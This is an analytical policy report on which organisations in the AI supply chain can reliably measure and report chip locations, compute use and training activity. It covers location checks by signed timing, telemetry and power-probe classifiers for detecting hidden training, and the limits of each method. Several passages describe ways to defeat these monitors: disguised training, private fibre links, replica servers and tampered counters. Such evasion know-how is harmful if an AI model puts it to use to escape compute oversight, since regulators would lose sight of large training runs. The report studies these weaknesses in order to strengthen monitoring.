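# Who in the AI Supply Chain Should Measure and Report Compute, Energy, Fine-Tuning, Use and Incidents

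## The five layers and what makes one a reliable observer

The AI supply chain is the network of organisations that design chips, own data centres, train models, adapt them and put them to use. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls one organisation upstream of another when the first supplies inputs that the second's AI work depends on. It uses news articles, press releases and company blogs to map about 9,700 organisations. The map is incomplete because private deals do not appear in public documents.

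Governments and researchers want regular figures from this network on five things: the computing power AI uses, the energy it consumes, how people modify models after release, what they use them for, and incidents in which something goes wrong. No single organisation sees all five. Business secrecy is part of the reason, but a bigger one is that each organisation sees only its own part of the network. A chip maker doesn't learn of a clinic's complaints, for example, and the clinic can't observe the data centre where a developer trained its chatbot.

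The five figures bear on safety in different ways. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes compute (computing work done for AI) as a rough proxy for a model's capabilities, and points out that larger systems can show abilities that smaller ones lack. Regulators can therefore use compute figures to pick out models for extra testing before anyone knows what they can do. Energy figures matter mainly for emissions and electricity supply. They bear on safety less directly, by giving a second estimate of how much computing a site does, since chips turn electricity into computation. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, can add capabilities or remove safety features. Figures on use show which jobs people give to AI and how they misuse it. Incident counts are the only figures of the five that record failures directly.

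Two units of compute recur in this report. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, typically an addition or multiplication. An accelerator-hour is one hour of work by an accelerator, a specialised AI chip such as a GPU or Google's TPU. Converting between them requires the chip's top speed and the share of that speed the work achieves. Suppose an accelerator can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that. Ten thousand such chips running for 90 days use 21.6 million accelerator-hours and do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20%, the FLOP count halves but the accelerator-hours stay the same. Whoever rents out the chips has the hours from billing, but the software's developer is better placed to know the percentage.

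### One model, from the chip sale to the clinic

In an imaginary case, a developer trains a language model on rented chips and releases it. A software company adapts the model for medical paperwork, and a chain of clinics uses the result. The case has five roles, or layers, and one company can hold several of them.

The first layer is the chip maker, along with the exporters and resellers who pass its products on. The chip maker's systems hold the order, the serial numbers and the name of the first buyer. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy NVIDIA's chips directly from the company, some from server builders such as Dell, and some through a handful of large distributors who sell to many small resellers around the world. A resale may leave no trace in NVIDIA's records, and sales records contain nothing about the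 computing that the chips later do.

In the imaginary case, a cloud operator, a company that runs data centres and rents out their capacity, buys the accelerators. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a company can learn about its customers. At a minimum, it has billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. The technical data include telemetry, which is readings from the running hardware such as power draw, temperature and memory use. From these data the operator can probably tell whether a customer is training a model, which sets its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or running inference, which uses the finished model to produce output. The operator can also estimate the FLOP, so it can tell when a customer is training something very large. To find out what the customer is teaching the model, it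 would have to inspect the code and data on its machines, which would break the confidentiality it sells.

The developer has that missing knowledge because it wrote the code, chose the data and keeps the logs, including those from experiments and abandoned runs that came before the final one. It usually doesn't see the electricity bill, which goes to the company that owns the building and cools the chips. After release, every prompt and answer passes through the developer's servers if it hosts the model itself and sells access, but none do if it publishes the weights for download.

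Next, the software company fine-tunes the model on thousands of clinical letters. It knows which letters it used and can compare the model before and after fine-tuning, but it knows little about the underlying model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that fine-tuners may lack the information to identify the risks they have added, and that the original developers cannot predict every modification. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a similar lack of technical information among companies that build hiring software on other firms' models.

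The clinics, as deployers, are the last layer. They see the patient, the task, the answer and what the staff did with it, which nobody upstream sees. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), users understand best how they will use a system but may not know about faults that others found earlier in the supply chain.

A fault can also arise from how the layers interact. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a mental health chatbot that an employer offers its staff. An employee types that he feels overwhelmed. A company database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classification service labels the case a crisis, and an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and run) writes a therapeutic reply. His moment of stress leads to a formal report on him. The classification service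 handled only one request, and the developer of the open-weight model may have seen nothing. Only the employer could reconstruct the sequence, provided it kept records of each step.

### Measuring, reporting and checking

Saying that a layer "should report" compute or incidents can mean that it should measure them, report them or check the reports. Europe's carbon market separates these jobs. Under the rules described in the European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*, a factory measures and reports its own emissions because it has the meters. It follows a monitoring plan that the authority has already approved and writes an annual report. An accredited verifier checks the report, and the factory submits it to the authority by 31 March.

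Companies in the AI supply chain often measure activity without reporting it. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted NVIDIA chips remotely through Amazon Web Services. Amazon must have metered that use in some form to charge for it. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, the case came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. Better metering would not have helped, because Amazon had no duty to find out who the customer was and tell the government.

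Reports without checks are just as common. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how that practice has turned out in other industries. They want independent auditors to see confidential material and publish conclusions, as financial auditors do. For compute, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives inspectors two tasks, confirming that a company's declared uses comply with the rules and confirming that it has no large undeclared uses. The second task may be harder than it looks, because an inspector can examine the logs of a declared training run but has nothing to start from when a run is undeclared.

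A company with good meters and a motive to understate its figures can still be the right one to measure, as long as someone else checks the results.

### Five tests

A layer is a reliable observer of a quantity when it does well on five tests. Its reliability can differ by quantity, so a cloud operator may be excellent at measuring accelerator-hours but useless for tracking medical errors.

A layer has *access* to a quantity if that quantity passes through its own systems. *VERA* (2026) presents a dashboard that organisations can use to assess language models against the EU AI Act. VERA's developers evaluated Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on hardware they controlled and recorded 0.0169 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The electricity used to train Llama passed through other people's meters, and an organisation that downloads the model may have no way to observe it.

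A layer can have perfect access to its own part of the supply chain and still miss most cases, so *coverage*, the share of cases it sees, is a separate test. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer could split its training among several cloud operators. Each operator would then measure its part correctly, but each part could fall below the size at which a rule applies.

*Detail* means that a reading is specific enough to act on. Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that the next administration revoked, set special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes. A cloud operator's telemetry can reveal a large training run but not whether the data were biological sequences, so a regulator enforcing that rule could not have relied on the operator alone.

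The test of *resistance to false reporting* asks whether someone can forge the reading and whether the observer gains by misstating it. Serial numbers, for example, are a good reading when the person showing them has no reason to lie. Avellar and Grunewald recount a 2026 US indictment that alleges both forgery and a motive to misreport. Three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, one of them an executive, are accused of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. They allegedly had inspectors shown non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines already shipped. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm.

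The fifth test is the *risk to privacy and trade secrets*. Records about a system also contain information about people and other companies. In a survey for *Accountability Capture* (2025), 41% of responses reported keeping information about users, and 29% about employees of other organisations. The paper also cites Amazon, which used sales records from sellers on its retail platform to find profitable markets and launch competing products. A cloud operator that also trains models would be in a similar position if a reporting rule required it to study its customers' training runs.

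Detailed measurement conflicts with privacy at every layer. To find out what data a customer trains on, someone has to look at the data. Lu argues in *Compute Monitoring* (2025) that in the United States such monitoring raises constitutional problems once it requires access to encrypted user data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will let customers prove facts about a workload without revealing its contents, though in 2024 they thought this still needed research. Until it works at scale, coarse figures such as accelerator-hours have the advantage of revealing little about a workload.

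### One company in several layers

The imaginary case had a different company at every step, but Google holds most of those roles itself. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credited the company's performance to its AI investments and "full-stack approach" (*Q1 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Google designs accelerators and rents them out. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts four new TPU systems in a single year. Google has also begun to sell TPUs as hardware, while keeping most for itself (Ghoshal, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, 2026). It trains the Gemini models and offers them in an app with 1 billion users (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026).

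A company that makes its own chips, runs its own data centers and trains its own models can follow a training run from the chip to the finished product in its own records. It has better access and more detail than any outsider, but its reports are harder to check. A sale between two companies leaves an invoice on each side, and a rental leaves a bill and a customer's name. When Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own buildings, there is no second company whose books an inspector could compare. Published accounts are too coarse to replace those records. Google Cloud's revenue was $30.71 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Haranas (2026), in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*, reported that sales of TPU systems contributed meaningfully to its growth. The revenue figure therefore mixes chips sold with chips rented.

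One remedy is to assign duties by role, whatever the company's main business. Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape rules on compute by labelling its use of its own data centre as internal. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts 1,901 AI incidents, similarly identifies who held each role in the system that caused the harm. A platform whose own AI answers the public counts as the deployer, and a provider that leaks its users' data counts as the deployer of that processing. Assigning roles settles who must report but does not create an independent observer, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see how a company allocates its compute and uses its models internally.

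### What the developer loses with open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy, alter and run the model, and the developer's systems don't record any of this. But outsiders can see the model more clearly because they can examine it directly. Neumann and Singh caution that the software and services around an open model can still be opaque.

If the new user rents chips, a cloud operator still sees the accelerator-hours, but not if the user runs the model on its own hardware. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) notes that a user may be its own host, with a self-contained AI appliance on its premises, and Google's hardware sales show that large suppliers now serve such customers. Suppose the clinics in the imaginary case buy such a machine and run a downloaded model on it. The chip maker or a reseller has a record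 of the sale. Only the clinics can see the rest, from the electricity used to the bad advice a patient received. They can also fine-tune the model whenever they like, and then no company upstream knows which version is handling the patients' paperwork.

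## Where chips are and who holds them

Chip makers have the best count of how many accelerators exist, and only a few companies design them, so a regulator could get a nearly complete production figure from those firms. Finding out who holds the chips a year later is much harder, and most of what outsiders know about that problem comes from smuggling cases. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces those controls, needs to know where chips go after the sale. A safety regulator would need the same information to find companies able to train a very large model.

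### Sales records

A chip may pass through a server builder, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the customer. Each seller records only its own buyer, so only the reseller knows who ended up with the chip. Avellar and Grunewald think it is infeasible to follow every chip through this network. They suggest tracing a random sample by matching licences and invoices against shipping documents and the receiving warehouse's logs. This would mostly show whether US companies are selling directly to prohibited buyers, because chips become hard to trace once a foreign company owns them.

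US law gives chip makers little reason to track chips after delivery. NVIDIA and the server builders are liable for a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. BIS guidance limits wilful ignorance. Sellers must ask questions about a suspicious order, and they may not tell sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. Without a warning sign, though, a seller can stop paying attention once the chips are delivered. Licence applications and export filings show the government what a buyer has received but not what it still has. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from a special class of data centres that it has approved in advance.

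Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Such estimates start from the roughly ten schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed and add a guess about the rest. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET told Tavenner that it matters a great deal whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%. The true total would be twice the known total at 50% and ten times the known total at 90%.

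People who trace restricted chips often work without the chip maker's records. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify three pathways by which restricted NVIDIA chips probably reach Chinese users. It covers purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia and the ownership of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth of chips.

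NVIDIA's public position has changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee he did believe smugglers were moving computers with NVIDIA chips in them. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) added that he had not believed Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company now under scrutiny, was diverting chips. These statements may all be sincere, but a company that earns money on each sale, under a law that makes its liability depend on what it knew, is a poor judge of where its products went unless it has something to measure.

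### Timing a chip's reply

Recent AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that makes it possible to check their location. In a delay-based check, a "landmark" server at a known, trusted site sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its key and sends back. The signature shows that this particular chip replied, and the random number shows that nobody recorded the reply earlier. The server also times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, that time limits how far the chip can be from the server.

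Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a company has a licence to use a chip in Singapore, and a landmark server there sends the chip a number and receives the signed reply after 2 milliseconds. The signal has covered at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, and probably closer because signing takes some of the time. If smugglers move the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, a reply over fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds. Putting a relay machine in Singapore wouldn't help them, because the relay doesn't have the chip's signing key and must pass the number on to Shenzhen.

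A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server timing it, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because network congestion can delay an honest owner's reply too. A smuggler can therefore hide a chip's location by slowing its replies, but can't easily make a chip that has left Singapore appear to still be there. So the check is useful only if the owner must produce a fast reply.

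Avellar and Grunewald warn that some owners could also use private high-speed lines to make a chip look closer than it is. This works when the verifier assumes signals travel more slowly than they can. Because ordinary internet traffic takes detours, a verifier might assume 100 kilometres per millisecond and conclude from a 2-millisecond round trip that the chip is within 100 kilometres. With a straight private fibre, the chip could be 200 kilometres away. The verifier can prevent this by assuming the physical limit for fibre, 200 kilometres per millisecond, but the circle in which the chip could be is then larger. Radio links run at nearly the full speed of light, so a verifier worried about those would have to allow 300 kilometres. An attacker who takes over a landmark server can falsify the times, and one who extracts a chip's key can sign from anywhere.

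*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal for the method from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), accepts that the method is much less precise than GPS but argues that it is harder to fake. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software work would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

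However, a chip in a crate can't respond to a landmark server, so this method misses chips in transit or storage. For example, Crawford's *Where Are the Chips Now?* (2026) relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 of NVIDIA's H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. To follow chips in transit, US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which also draws on Reuters.

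### Papers, visits, cameras and the post

Avellar and Grunewald compare delay-based checks with five other ways of establishing where a chip is. They rate a method's effectiveness "high" if even a state-backed buyer would find it difficult to evade. A sophisticated actor can get round a "medium" method, and a moderately resourced one can defeat a "low" method alone.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access it requires |
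|---|---|---|---|
| Paper trail | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Video tour that an auditor directs | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return request | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based check | Novel | High | Not invasive |

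These ratings are the two researchers' judgements, not test results. The "high" for delay-based checks looks generous, because the same paper describes ways to beat them.

The "high" for on-site inspection also needs a condition. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the conspirators defeated physical inspections with dummy servers and copied serial-number stickers. Drawing on the indictment, Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors look for tampered labels, get the names and credentials of the facility's representatives in advance, and check them at the door. The credential check might have exposed the defendant who allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. Above all, inspectors should test whether the machines work, ideally by having a powered-on chip sign a message with its key, which a dummy server can't do.

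Inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be in the building, and the sales records show that they often won't have one. Even without a list, they could notice that a buyer of thousands of chips has a building too small to hold them.

Video costs less than a visit but is easier to fake, because software can now replace a live camera feed with a synthetic one. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors give unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code, and that each fixed camera be in view of another.

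Random return requests would let BIS check chips without sending an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Suppose a company has secretly sold 200 of the 1,000 chips it has on paper. If BIS asks for ten, it has about an 89% chance of requesting at least one that was sold. If the company has sold only 20, that chance is less than 20%. Owners already remove chips to replace faulty ones. In a study of 1,056 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. An owner might still send a replica or move a serial number from one chip to another, so embassy staff would need training to spot both.

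CSET's researchers, who call this method mail-in inspection, rate it less favourably. They assessed whether each type of location check was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and Tavenner reports that only physical inspections and delay-based checks passed. Mail-in inspections fell short on security. The two groups may differ mainly in how much they trust an embassy clerk to recognise a fake. The CSET team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This is good evidence on relative cost, but the simulation depends on assumptions about how smugglers respond, and Feldgoise says the deterrent effect is unknowable. Both groups favour a similar approach, with cheap delay-based checks running all the time and people visiting when something looks wrong.

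### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's own software

No US law yet requires location verification for chips. The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Eight House members introduced their version the same month (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November 2026, lawmakers were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators expected to finish the defence bill's text in December.

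The committee's version would give the Commerce Secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that leave the country. Instead of a delay-based check, Commerce could accept periodic audits at the buyer's site or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), attestations from companies. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise, rightly notes that periodic audits need not be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*).

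The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do the tracking. Foster has an interest in saying so, but NVIDIA's own product makes "infeasible" hard to defend, at least for new chips.

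That product is Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA introduced in 2025 as optional software. It judges location from server telemetry and communication delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Fleet Intelligence covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, no list of chip models and no total to compare that number with. NVIDIA's signed self-reporting also works only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, although researchers have built a rudimentary delay-based check for the older H100.

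Companies choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence, and a smuggler would leave it off. A missing report would be a clue only if someone had a list of the chips that should be reporting. Alphabet has such a list for its TPUs because it runs the data centres that hold them, and it reportedly already tracks them there to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

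### Hardware that meters its own work

Engineers have proposed chips that would report what they compute as well as where they are. NVIDIA's H100 already has some of the necessary hardware, including counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power. However, Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that NVIDIA designed these counters for debugging and that they lack protection against tampering by the chip's owner.

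One proposal would scatter small security blocks across the chip, each holding an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, prefer to seal the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could sign a statement such as "this model took less than a given number of FLOP to train" without revealing the code or data. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key.

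This would provide information that sales records can't, with less harm to trade secrets than having an inspector read a customer's code. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but nobody has a working prototype, and the slowdown from sending all traffic through a second processor is still unknown. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. Even if chip makers had started at the beginning of 2026, wide deployment would take until mid-2031 at the earliest, and chips already in use would never have the feature.

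### What chip makers should report

Until then, chip makers should report how many accelerators of each model they make, and the serial number, first buyer and delivery address of each, because they can observe these well. They should also report replacements, returns, failed location checks and any evidence of diversion. Distributors, server builders and resellers should report the next buyer, because the chip maker can't. These reports would all have to go into one registry. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run it, but doubt that every foreign reseller and government would cooperate. BIS could still use gaps in the registry to decide which resellers to examine first.

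A government registry is also safer for buyers than one that NVIDIA keeps. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that NVIDIA now asks neoclouds for lists of their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips. These lists may help NVIDIA spot front companies, but they also give a dominant supplier details of its customers' business while it decides who gets scarce hardware.

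Even a perfect registry would reveal little about what the chips are doing. It would give an upper limit on computing, since each chip has a top speed, but ten thousand accelerators in a known building could be training a large model, answering a chatbot's users or standing idle. It wouldn't identify the user either. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for a US company or belong to a training cluster under an intermediary with ties to China. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad without owning chips, so a November 2026 US rule on remote access limits how much overseas data centres may supply to them without a licence. Telling these cases apart takes billing records and telemetry, which the cloud operator has.

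## How much computing power a cloud customer uses, and for what

In 2024 Heim and colleagues proposed that regulators build on the records that cloud operators keep to bill their customers. For AI, cloud operators could keep records, verify what customers declare and, in some cases, refuse service. Airlines already keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people, and banks do similar work to prevent money laundering.

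A cloud operator can learn a lot about a customer's computing without opening the customer's files. It has the name and means of payment on the account, and its allocation logs record which accelerators the customer held at each moment. The network layout shows whether fast connections link those accelerators. Training a big model takes thousands of chips on one fast network because the chips constantly exchange results, while a company answering chatbot queries can often spread its machines over several sites. Telemetry also records power and memory use.

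### From accelerator-hours to FLOP

Avellar and Grunewald give the formula an operator would use to turn its logs into a FLOP figure:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Utilisation, the share of its top speed that a chip achieves, is well below 100% in real training, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. It moves the total a long way, as the earlier example shows for a customer with 10,000 accelerators that each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second:

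| Utilisation | FLOP over 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 20% | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

Well-tuned training software commonly reaches 35% to 50%, while poorly tuned software may reach only 10% to 20%. A 10²⁵ FLOP threshold would cover this customer at 20% but not at 10%, although the bill would be the same.

The operator knows the number of accelerators and their peak speed, and its logs record when they were active. Billed hours alone can overstate the active time, since a customer may reserve chips and leave some idle. The least certain figure is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. NVIDIA's built-in "GPU utilisation" reading instead gives the share of time in which a chip was doing any work at all, so a chip can show 100% while achieving 40% of its top speed.

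Avellar and Grunewald suggest either assuming a standard utilisation rate for the billed hours or estimating utilisation from power draw. A standard rate makes reports comparable, but it underestimates the computing power used by a company with excellent software and overestimates it for a wasteful one. Power draw is a better measure of whether a chip is busy than of how many operations it completes, because moving data also uses electricity.

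Peak speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so two operators who assume different number formats could report figures a factor of two apart for the same job. Operators should therefore report accelerator-hours by chip model, and state the utilisation and number format they assumed for any FLOP figure. A regulator can then redo the calculation when a better estimate becomes available, for instance from the developer's training logs.

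### Telling training from inference

Inference passes text through a model once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much as inference for the same amount of text. Training also produces a different pattern of power and memory use.

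Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether an operator could recognise that pattern from readings that NVIDIA chips already provide. They took nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and the traffic between the chip and its host computer. None of these reveals the customer's code, data or model weights, and collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the work. An alternative that uses much more detailed counters makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

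The two researchers ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work such as physics simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They then used labelled examples to build a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, to identify whether half-minute stretches of readings came from training. Its accuracy was 98.2%. Labelling every run as training would have been correct for about 62% of them. When they tested the classifier on each chip model using only examples from the other eight to build it, its accuracy was above 99% for every model.

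Even an error rate under 2% could cause problems for an operator with many customers. The classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of the readings from other work as training. If an operator checked 10,000 jobs, of which 100 were training, it would correctly flag 99 of the 100 at the measured rates and wrongly flag about 300 of the others. About three-quarters of the flags would be false. The problem should be smaller in practice, because a cloud that specialises in AI has a higher share of training jobs and a regulator would care mostly about jobs that occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Watching a job for longer may not remove the problem if the classifier misreads that job in the same way every time.

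The classifier gives a probability, and somebody has to set the threshold at which the operator raises a flag. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to choose a low threshold and accept more false alarms, and a cloud operator to choose a high one to avoid flagging legitimate customers. That is a good reason for the regulator to set the threshold, or at least to know it. Otherwise, an operator could report less by raising the threshold, without falsifying any data.

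Customers can lower the classifier's accuracy by disguising their training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 kinds of disguise, each time leaving the kind being tested out of the classifier's training data, and average accuracy was about 92%. For the hardest kinds, designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, it recognised between 43% and 87% of the training. It recognised at least 99.6% of disguised jobs that used several chips together. The largest machines in the experiments had eight chips, so the results do not directly cover runs on tens of thousands. They probably hold at that scale, because chips that train together produce traffic that a monitor can notice. Small jobs are harder to recognise, but they matter less for rules about very large models.

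### Who controls the readings

These results depend on readings that nobody has tampered with. A customer who rents part of someone else's machine controls its own software but not the system underneath, so it can't easily alter what the operator reads. The operator can alter the readings, because the chip's counters aren't protected against the chip's owner. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even NVIDIA's H100 has no sealed log that would reveal a change.

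A cloud operator's telemetry is therefore good evidence about its customers but poor evidence about the operator itself. This matters most when the operator also develops AI, as Google does. Telemetry could also be less reliable when a customer rents whole machines and installs its own system software, because the customer may then control the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured a chip's power draw from outside instead of using the chip's own counters. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even though it had not seen the test models before. The clearest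 sign of training was a brief dip in power draw during the weight update, when the chip mainly moves data.

Disguising the training lowered accuracy here too. In 680 further traces covering four kinds of disguised training, the classifier recognised at least 99% of the traces for three kinds, even when it had no examples of that kind, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. A rule aimed at that weakness raised the figure to 98% or more. Disguised training also took 1.4 to 3.3 times as long as the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning of the same model.

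An inspector who owns the probe doesn't have to trust the operator's software. But someone has to install the probe on the machine and guard it, and a large site has tens of thousands of chips. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so nobody knows how well the method works on other chip models. For now the probe looks most useful for spot checks, in which an inspector could fit it to a few randomly chosen chips and compare its traces with the operator's telemetry for the same minutes.

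Monfared and colleagues studied a method that doesn't require trusting the chip or its host. A remote computer sends the chip a new calculation and times the response, and a chip that is busy with other work returns the result late. The delay could reveal that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not whether the hidden work is training. The test calculations also use power and take up capacity that the operator could have sold. The researchers present their measurements as indications of use rather than proof.

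### Customers who use several clouds

Each operator measures only the work on its own machines, so its figure for a customer is a minimum for that customer's total use. Developers often have ordinary reasons to use more than one operator, such as price or a shortage of chips. By 2024, for example, Anthropic had arrangements with both Amazon and Google.

Suppose a developer trains a model in three stages of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each with a different operator. The total, 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above the threshold of 10²⁶ at which Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a training run, but each operator would see an amount of compute less than half the threshold.

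Seferis and Fist argued in 2025 that regulators could detect training that a developer has split in this way. Rahman and Tajdari point out that the argument relies on each operator being able to classify the work on its own chips. Otherwise, the operators could add up a customer's hours but couldn't separate those spent on training from those spent answering users.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform for cloud operators to share information about customers, as banks do to spot fraud that looks harmless at any single bank. The platform would need a common way to identify customers, because a developer might be listed as a parent company at one operator and as a subsidiary with a different name at another. It would also have to avoid double counting, because operators rent capacity from one another. If one operator leases a building full of chips from another and rents the chips to a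 developer, both could report the same hours of use. Only the operator that deals with the final user should report the use, and the company that leased out the building should report the lease.

Operators compete with each other, and some of them train models, so a platform that let them see each other's customers would reveal commercial plans. It would be safer for every operator to report its large customers' computing use to a government office or an independent auditor, which would add up each customer's use and contact operators only when a total crossed the threshold. The total would still leave out chips the customer owns and capacity it rents in countries that don't take part.

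### Who is behind the account

A billing name is weaker evidence than a meter reading, because anyone can set up a company. Know-your-customer checks are meant to establish who controls the company. Under the stricter checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose for risky chip sales, the seller collects the buyer's registration number, directors, main shareholders and parent companies, as well as the chips' intended use and the address where they will run. The seller then compares the names with US lists of restricted parties, usually through a commercial screening service. The same steps would suit a cloud operator taking on a large new customer.

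The two researchers rate these checks "medium" in effectiveness. A screening service can find only the links in its database, and a sophisticated buyer can hide behind several layers of companies. The researchers describe the checks as a screen before a sale, not continuous monitoring. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud operator deals with the customer throughout the rental, so it can repeat the check when the customer changes owners or suddenly asks for ten times as many chips.

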